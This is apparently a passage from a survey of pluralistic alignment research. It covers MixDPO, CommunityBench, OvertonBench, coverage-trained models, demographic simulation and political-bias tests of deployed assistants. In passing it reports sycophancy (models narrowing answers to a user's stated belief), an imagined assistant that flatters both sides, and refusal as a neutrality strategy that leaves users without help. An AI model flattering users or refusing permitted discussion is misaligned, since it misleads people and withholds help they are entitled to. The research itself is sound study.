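Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, tested a related idea on choices from PRISM, Community Alignment and HH. DPO uses a fixed number, β, that sets how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the gap between two answers. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and minimises

−log E_β[1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))]

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and E_β is the average over β. β follows a log-normal distribution in one version and a gamma distribution in the other.

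MixDPO can't represent the two groups in the example. Since β is always positive, a gap in favour of the secular reply makes everyone more likely to choose it, some much more and some only slightly. In the model, the 40 look like people with a weak preference for the secular reply, or like errors. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people prefer a reply, but not in which reply they prefer.

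GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from two small trained models with answers from the same models after supervised fine-tuning alone. The table gives the win rates.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
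| HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Only three gains over DPO were statistically significant, all with Pythia. Both versions gained on PRISM, and the gamma version gained on Community Alignment, though there the trained model still lost to its starting point more often than it won. The gamma version's losses to DPO on HH, of 11 and 17 points, were also significant. Losses this large are hard to explain, because Imai and colleagues treat HH as a dataset with fairly uniform preferences, where their method should behave much like DPO.

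The headline gain of 11.2 points also depends on a weak baseline. In the fuller results in the paper's appendix, DPO scored 58.7% with Pythia on PRISM, which cuts the gamma version's lead to 5.3 points. The appendix also reports that a log-normal distribution fixed in advance scored 63.5%, while the learned version scored 61% at the main experiment's settings. It is therefore doubtful that learning how much people vary produced the gain.

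With Pythia on PRISM, both versions also widened the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. This is better evidence that no group was worse off, because it uses people's own choices. But the gap can also widen when a model becomes more confident about answers it already ranked correctly.

### Predicting how a community divides

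*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) avoided hidden groups by using 6,919 Reddit communities that people chose to join. In one task, 17 models read a description of a community, a post and about four comments, then predicted how the community's votes would divide among the comments. Lin and Wei measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and estimated vote shares (lower is better), the agreement between the two rankings of the comments (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and how often the model identified the community's favourite comment.

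| Model | Divergence | Rank agreement | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.113 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Grok-4 | 0.114 | 0.17 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.246 | 0.04 | 26% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence of all 17 models, but its rankings of comments barely matched the communities' preferences. It may have hedged by predicting similar vote shares for every comment. If the votes split 60/20/10/10, which is about as uneven as the benchmark's average, guessing 25% for each comment gives a divergence of about 0.10 with base-2 logarithms. The main results include no such baseline, so a low divergence can't show that a model captures a community's disagreements. Rank agreement is more informative, and the highest score on that measure, from Grok-4, was only 0.17. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

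The vote counts are estimates. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so a difference of five could mean 10 for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei inferred the totals from the post's overall share of positive votes. Comments that more people see also tend to collect more votes, which the benchmark would count as a stronger preference.

Models were more accurate when they read a community's conversations than when they read a summary, and least accurate when they had only basic information about the community. They were also less accurate for communities with few subscribers, whose preferences a single score is most likely to miss.

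## Testing the ways a model can answer people who disagree

A developer who knew exactly how opinions in a community divide would still have to decide how its model should answer. The model could set out every view people hold (Overton pluralism), follow whichever perspective the user specifies (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people do (distributional pluralism). A model can do well at one of these and badly at another, so each needs its own test.

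### Coverage and validity

An answer that sets out several views can leave out ones that people hold, and it can include ones that hardly anyone holds. Wu and Bodhwani measure these failures separately. If O_H is the set of views that people support and O_M is the set in the model's answer, then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

The bars count the views in a set, and ∩ picks out the views that appear in both. (Coverage here means the share of views in one answer. For candidate sets, it meant the share of prompts.)

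Suppose people hold five views on assisted dying. A model that lists three views, two of them among the five, has a coverage of 40% and a validity of 67%. If it lists twelve views, including all five, its coverage rises to 100% but its validity falls to 42%. A reader may well assume that the other seven views have real support when they don't. A test that measures only coverage would therefore reward false balance.

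### How many views eight models covered

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer includes it. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 45 from PRISM and the rest about US politics. The 1,208 participants were a representative sample of Americans. For each of three questions, each participant wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

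An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would score 0.17. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covers it raises the score to only 0.69, so a user who consulted all eight would on average miss about three views in ten. This is better evidence of monoculture than similar wording, because it comes from people who didn't find their own opinion in any of the answers.

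The score treats all views equally, however few people hold them. On gun control, the algorithm found six views, so an answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 0.33. Weighting each view by the size of its group would raise this to 0.66. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.52 that a model would get by always covering just the largest group's view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

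Human ratings are expensive, so the team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. The team gave Gemini each person's written view and their ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the prediction was just the average of the person's other ratings.

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted scores. But the team used predicted ratings for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Comparing the eight published predictions with the eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Gemini's predictions ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, whereas people ranked it seventh.

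### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several views without being asked. They used about 31,000 everyday situations, each with at least five reference views. SFT taught the models to list views and then summarise them. GRPO followed, with a reward that had three parts:

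- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of reference views that the answer matched
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of listed views that were distinct from one another
- up to 0.2 for following the format

An embedding model paired a listed view with a reference view only if each was the other's closest match, so five versions of one argument couldn't all earn credit.

The uniqueness reward was necessary. Without it, one model's answers kept getting longer during training, and on situations with ten reference views, the distinct share fell from 98% to 90%. Its coverage was no better. But when the maximum reward for uniqueness was as large as the maximum for coverage, coverage fell by about a quarter.

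The table compares the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with models that the team simply asked for several views. In the team's own test, a program estimated, from 0 to 100, how far each answer implied the reference views.

| Model | Team's own test | OvertonBench, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

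The trained model easily beat GPT-5.4 on views from the dataset used in its training, but scored slightly below it on OvertonBench. Some of the gain therefore carried over to new questions, though less than the first column suggests. A Gemini model scored the OvertonBench answers, so it remains unknown whether people would feel better represented.

The reward also has no term for validity, so it doesn't penalize a model for adding a view that nobody holds, as long as that view differs from the others. A language model wrote most of the reference views. People then checked them, which can remove bad views but may not reveal missing ones.

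### Do readers accept balanced answers?

Covering more viewpoints is of little use if people dislike the answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and immigration. Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% below approval of answers that took the reader's own side, and it differed by less than 5% between the two sides.

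That is a small sacrifice for an answer that both sides can accept. But participants saw only one answer per issue, so they never had to choose between a balanced answer and one that agreed with them.

Stray and colleagues guarded against false balance by including only disputes about values. For instance, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. A deployed model would have to separate questions of value from questions of fact itself, often within a single message.

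They also criticise the OvertonScore because it always rises as an answer includes more views, even if the added views put off other readers or make the answer too long. But their own format of two short paragraphs could omit most of the six views on gun control.

### When a changed answer is not a faithful one

A developer can avoid long lists by letting the user specify a perspective. The easy way to test this is to check whether the answer changes, but it could change into a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani instead compare the model with real members of the group before and after steering:

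Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D is any measure of the distance between two sets of percentages, and a positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. Suppose 60% of a country's Catholics say that divorce can be justified, and a model gives that answer 80% of the time by default. When prompted to answer as a Catholic, it gives that answer only 10% of the time. The model's answers moved 70 points, but the gap between them and the Catholics' answers grew from 20 points to 50, so Δ is −0.3.

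Wu and Bodhwani add three checks. The improvement should hold when the instruction is reworded, and steering shouldn't weaken unrelated abilities. Steering should also change little on questions where the group agrees with everyone else, because a model that produces a difference there is probably relying on a stereotype.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early system by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, tried to base perspectives on more than a label. It combines a general model with smaller ones, each trained on text associated with a particular community. The system presents several views by having another model summarise what the smaller ones wrote, and it estimates public opinion by averaging the smaller models' predictions.

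This design makes it easier to see where a view came from. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that the small models, however they are combined, cannot supply the views of a community that none of them represents. If none had been trained on religious writing, a mourner who asked for a religious perspective would have to rely on whatever the general model had learned.

The system's developers tested its multi-view answers by detecting values from a fixed list and by asking which of two answers seemed more pluralistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that neither test shows how much of the range of human views an answer covers. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system, it scored 0.389 on their version of OvertonBench, below the Qwen3 model they trained.

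### Flattery and the limits of personalisation

Steering can also narrow what a user sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) broke people's free-form comments into separate claims and checked how many of those claims models covered. Coverage consistently fell when the user revealed a belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy.

Whether narrowing a reply to fit the user is a problem depends on the request. A mourner who mentions her church probably wants a reply that fits her faith. But if she mentions it when asking about assisted dying, a reply that omits every secular argument may please her while misleading her about what other people think.

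Models that adapt to individuals carry other risks too, which Hannah Rose Kirk, the PRISM study's lead author, and colleagues discussed in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). Personalisation could make models more useful and reduce the power of a few developers to set norms for everyone. Without limits, it could also lead to mass profiling, invade privacy, reinforce prejudice and help people exploit the vulnerable. These benefits and risks are hard to separate. For example, a record that the mourner is religious and recently bereaved would help a chatbot console her, but would also help a fraudster target her. Kirk and colleagues leave open where the limits should lie and who should set them.

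### Simulating a population from its parts

For distributional pluralism, the test is how closely a model's percentages match a population's. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to predict a country's answers to a survey question without using any survey answers to train the model. (Their first author also co-wrote the survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani.) The method has four steps:

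1. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. Age and gender always count.
2. The method combines these traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. A model removes implausible combinations.
3. For each group, a model invents a typical member and then several different perspectives that people in the group might have.
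4. A model predicts the survey answers from each perspective. The method averages the predictions within each group, then across groups.

The size estimates are rough because they treat traits as independent. If 10% of a country's people are women over 65 and 30% have degrees, women over 65 with degrees get a weight of 3%, even if few women that age had the chance to study.

The team tested the method on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

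| Model predicting the answers | Prompt names only the country | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

The improvement is consistent, but the remaining errors are large. With base-2 logarithms, a model that predicts an even split when people actually divide 80/20 gets a distance of 0.27. Training on real survey answers can do much better. On questions kept out of that training, a Mistral model trained this way scored 0.217, against 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism, although Demographic Pluralism did better with the other three models.

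The figures in the table come from giving every group the same weight. Weighting groups by their estimated size did slightly worse, which is odd for a method meant to reproduce a population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for larger groups, which helps explain this. But with equal weights, the result depends on how the groups are defined, since splitting one group in two doubles its influence. Averaging many predictions also tends to spread the result more evenly across the possible answers, which can bring it closer to the views of a divided public whether or not the groups are realistic.

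A model can also match a country's overall answers while misrepresenting groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model reverses two groups' views and is wrong by 60 percentage points for each. Wu and colleagues report that their method's advantage holds for smaller groups too, but they had to reconstruct those groups' answers because GlobalOpinionQA gives only national figures.

A model can also have a low overall error and still miss an opinion entirely. If people split 70/20/10 among three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0, it has misplaced only 10% of the total, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

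Even a perfect match would suit a pollster better than a mourner, who would still get a secular or a spiritual reply by chance.

All these tests use fixed options. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) instead compares models' free text with individual people's responses, to find events, relationships and ways of expressing things that appear in people's responses but may be missing from the models' text.

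### Flattened and exaggerated countries

A model can come fairly close to each country's answers and still get the differences between countries wrong. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure those differences directly. For each question, they average the countries' percentages and calculate how far each country lies from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance). The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. Then

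CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the real answers

A CDP below 100% means that the model flattens the differences, and one above 100% means that it exaggerates them.

Suppose two countries split 80/20 and 20/80 on a question, so the average is 50/50 and the CD is 0.073. If a model predicts 60/40 and 40/60, its CD is 0.0073 and its CDP is 10%. The predicted gap between the countries is 20 percentage points, a third of the real 60, but the CDP is only 10% because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap.

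Chae and colleagues used four open-weight models to simulate 300 people per country. The simulated people answered six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a personality test in three.

| How the prompt described each person | CDP |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| A short persona, expanded and assigned to the country | 44–99% |
| A persona built from a detailed list of traits | 14–59% |

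After taking square roots to give a better sense of scale, prompts that named only the country made the differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times too large, while the detailed personas shrank them to roughly 40% to 80% of their actual size.

The detailed personas reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight combinations of model and survey. Yet in six of the eight, they also matched the countries' real answers most closely on the usual Jensen–Shannon measure. This can happen because the real differences between countries were small compared with the models' other errors. Giving every country the same average answers would by itself cause an error only 9% as large as a typical model's on the World Values Survey questions, and 2% as large on the personality test. A developer who relied on the usual measure could therefore choose a method that removes most of the differences between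 countries.

The personas may partly explain this result, since the team drew their traits from the same list for every country. The team also used only English prompts and models with at most 27 billion parameters.

The exaggeration seems to conflict with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models given only a society's name understate cultural differences. The two teams used different models, and Eriksson and colleagues compared average ratings, while CDP compares whole distributions. If a model almost always answers 3 for Kenyans and 4 for Germans, the averages differ by only one point, but the distributions hardly overlap, so the countries look far more different from each other than they are.

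CDP also doesn't measure whether a model attributes answers to the right country. In the example with two countries, a model that swapped their answers would score 100%, so CDP misses the same kind of reversal as a comparison with the combined population does. Comparing the model's answers for each country with that country's real answers would reveal the error. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) likewise proposes measuring separately how well a model matches each culture and how distinct it keeps them.

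### Where the evidence is thin

Wu and Bodhwani also counted how often researchers had studied each form of pluralism. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 stated one of the three aims and compared models with a defined human population. Of these, 4 addressed Overton pluralism, 16 steerable and 18 distributional, with some works counted under more than one form. The pattern was similar among peer-reviewed works, with counts of 2, 10 and 12.

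These counts depend on the rules for inclusion. The survey lists Modular Pluralism under steerable and distributional pluralism but not under Overton pluralism, although the system also produces multi-view answers. It lists Fu and colleagues' method under Overton, even though a language model wrote most of their reference views. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts describe their own collection and don't show which approach is more mature or works better.

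All four Overton assignments treat the population as a whole, so none checks whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular country or group, such as Muslims or people over 65. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several groups the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible. The results could also show whether anyone in a group supports a view that a model associates with it.

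## Political and cultural balance in deployed assistants

The assistants people use every day combine a model with a *system prompt*, instructions that the company places before each conversation and often revises. Users, developers and outside testers have tried to measure whether the assistants' answers favour one political side. Their results for the same company's models can differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

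### Which way Americans think the answers lean

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 language models and rate their slant. The models had answered 30 political questions, including whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. Participants made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

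Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall describes a later round from the late summer of 2025, in which Gemini was again the exception among the major models, but people rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the most left-leaning. The direction of the slant therefore looks more consistent than the ranking of companies.

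Republicans saw more left-wing slant than other people did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models for which Hall gives separate results. The team had chosen questions whose answers depend on values, so people were probably not just mistaking facts for opinions. But a score of zero means only that Americans saw no slant, and people from another country might rate the same answers differently.

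The researchers also added a simple instruction to answer neutrally. The answers became more ambivalent, and people, especially Republicans, saw less left-leaning slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly higher approval for answers that took the reader's side than for balanced ones. The results may differ because Stray's team wrote answers to take a side, whereas Hall's team classified them by the slant people perceived. A reader who agrees with an answer may well call it unslanted.

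### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. For example, a charged conservative prompt about the border calls immigration an invasion, and its liberal counterpart calls border enforcement racist.

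GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI's political bias evaluation scores models from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

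That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative prompts aren't equivalent. The mildly liberal question about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigration, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. If charged prompts differ in the same way, a gap in scores could come from their subjects as well as their slant.

OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers show signs of political bias. Most answers in that traffic had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one answer in a hundred concerned politics, or up to 10% if one in a thousand did.

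### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that does use matched requests. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics, and each pair contains similar requests from opposing political perspectives. For instance, one user might ask for a persuasive essay on one party's healthcare policy, and another for an essay on the other party's.

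Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model counted as even-handed if it helped both users with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader separately recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers. Many of the prompts ask for an argument, a story or a joke, so an assistant can be even-handed while giving each side a one-sided answer.

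The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so GPT-5's 89% for even-handedness may not apply to ChatGPT.

Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. A model that has acquired a political lean in training may fail to detect the same lean in an answer, and his team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked to classify news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Classifying articles is a different task from grading answers using detailed instructions,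 but both require judging where the political centre is.

Anthropic's Claude grader and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This agreement and the slightly higher scores for Gemini and Grok make it unlikely that the grader simply favoured Claude. But the check can't rule out a shared bias, because two models with the same political lean would also agree with each other. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could ask people with different politics to rate the same answers.

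The Claude Opus 4.5 system card (the technical document a company publishes with a new model) reports the same three measures. The scores here are all for models from 2025 or earlier, which both companies have since replaced.

### One pair of prompts, three verdicts

Grok scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test in the same year that Americans rated it the most left-leaning major model. The two results may come from different versions of Grok, but both could be correct even if the version was the same.

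The table shows how three imaginary assistants would probably fare with two users who have opposite views on the death penalty. One user writes, "Executions are murder by the state. Why do we still allow them?" The other writes, "Killers deserve to die. Why do executions take so long?"

| What the assistant does | Equal treatment | No stated opinion | Users' perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly with each user, at equal length | Passes | Fails, because it adopts both opinions | One answer leans left and the other right, so the average is neutral |
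| Gives both users the same arguments for and against, with better evidence against executions | Passes | Passes, but may lose marks for coverage | Leans left |
| Declines to discuss the subject with either user | Fails, because it helps neither | Passes, but loses marks for refusing | No slant, and little use |

A test of equal treatment compares two answers, so an assistant that flatters both sides can pass it. A rule against stating opinions catches this flattery, but an assistant can still favour one side through the evidence it chooses. Readers may notice this slant, as they seem to have done with Grok, but their ratings also depend on their own politics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests each combine several measures, which reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

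Anthropic's grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, so a model that accurately reports lopsided evidence in a factual dispute could lose marks. Hall cites a case of excessive neutrality from February 2024, when Gemini was asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and left the decision to each individual. Google quickly fixed that answer, but a model still has to identify which questions have a factual answer before it can decide whether to be neutral.

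### An audit with a thirty-word limit

Newer models look much more one-sided in a *Washington Post* test. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

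The *Post* told the models to write at most 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old, which leaves little room to present two sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with two of the models and removed these conditions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
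|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*'s result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed about a third of the questions, including one on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Arguing against conquest is little evidence of left-wing bias, so some filter of this kind is reasonable. But the critic chose the cutoff after the *Post* had published its results, and a different cutoff would change the figure.

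The *Post* also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, though the effect was within the margin of error.

An answer can mention both sides without treating them equally, as the second imaginary assistant shows. When the critic had two newer models rescore the final set of answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. On a separate scale for overall leaning, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left, while 81.1% of Claude's were even-handed. The newer models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hall's objection to self-grading applies too, although the critic checked samples by hand.

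The replication provides evidence of a mild leftward lean in GPT-5.5 and a smaller one in Claude. It also shows that the *Post*'s 80% figure reflects how GPT-5.5 answers under unusual instructions, not what a typical ChatGPT user sees.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be completely politically neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political outlooks reject. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hard to know. Even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes produce a biased answer, because it draws its words at random.

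They conclude that developers should aim for approximations, and describe eight:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Users may be confused, and the facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
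| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats users and comparable topics alike | It ignores what individuals need |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's politics | It reinforces what they already think |
| System transparency | The company discloses the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models that lean different ways | Unsafe or misleading models may spread |

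Some of these conflict. Anthropic's paired prompts mainly test uniform neutrality, while the flatterer in the death penalty example practises reflective neutrality. Reasonable pluralism is close to an Overton answer.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations four models used. GPT-4o gave pluralistic answers to 99.3% of questions about political opinion, whereas DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and scored best overall. People who checked 15 answers per dataset agreed with its labels 75% of the time. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's first round, Americans rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, so readers may not see an answer as balanced even if a model labels it pluralistic.

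The most serious objection to the impossibility argument is that it rules out only absolute neutrality. Philosophers also discuss *neutrality of justification*, which requires only that the reasons for a rule don't assume that one way of life is better than another. A company could meet that standard if its reason for presenting both sides of the death penalty debate is to let users decide for themselves. Fisher and colleagues concede that this kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept its underlying values, such as tolerance. Developers therefore don't need to worry about the full claim in the paper's title, though Fisher and colleagues are still right that every approximation of neutrality involves tradeoffs.

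Approximating neutrality makes sense even though perfect neutrality doesn't exist, because people can agree that one answer is more slanted than another without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would look like. Comparisons like those in the 2025 user study require only agreement about which answer is more slanted.

Neutrality through diversity depends on models that differ, so algorithmic monoculture undermines it. Fisher and colleagues define this kind of neutrality as high enough variance between models' answers, but models ranging from the centre to the left would meet that definition while offering conservatives little. Branding doesn't guarantee diversity either. The conservative platform Gab advertises its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers in the *Post*'s test gave only left-leaning arguments.

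### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out the order's two principles:

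- *Truth-seeking* means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that models must be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The rule for developers concerns what they intend and what they conceal, so a lean that a model picks up by accident from its training text wouldn't clearly break it. Such a lean might still conflict with the broader demand that models be neutral.

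OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts, but OMB sets no passing score. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB's guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

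Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The choice of test can change a model's apparent bias as much as it did for GPT-5.5, so a vendor that picks its own test has a lot of influence over the result.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause based on the principles. The March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but kept the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version, issued on September 28, replaced the detailed neutrality duties with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA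 Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on October 19, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

The government has kept considerable discretion. It can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people will disagree about what "ideological" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on vendors, though the shorter version gives them less room to do so.

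These rules cover only what the government buys, although companies may offer the same models to the public. It isn't clear that political pressure has changed the models much. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. Quizzes are a weak guide to open-ended answers, but the *Post*'s test also found left-leaning answers nearly a year after the order.

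Governments can also require disclosure without requiring neutrality. Fisher and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and a California law on training data as examples of rules that can promote transparency.

### Beyond American politics

None of these tests can establish whether an assistant is balanced in Brazil or India. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall surveyed Americans, Anthropic focused on American political debates, and OpenAI began its testing in American English. OpenAI reports that early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions, but gives no scores for those regions.

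Translating the American prompts wouldn't be enough, because countries argue about different issues and have different political centres. The LessWrong critic notes that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public healthcare, so a default answer that takes public healthcare for granted could seem left-wing in Houston but neutral in Toronto.

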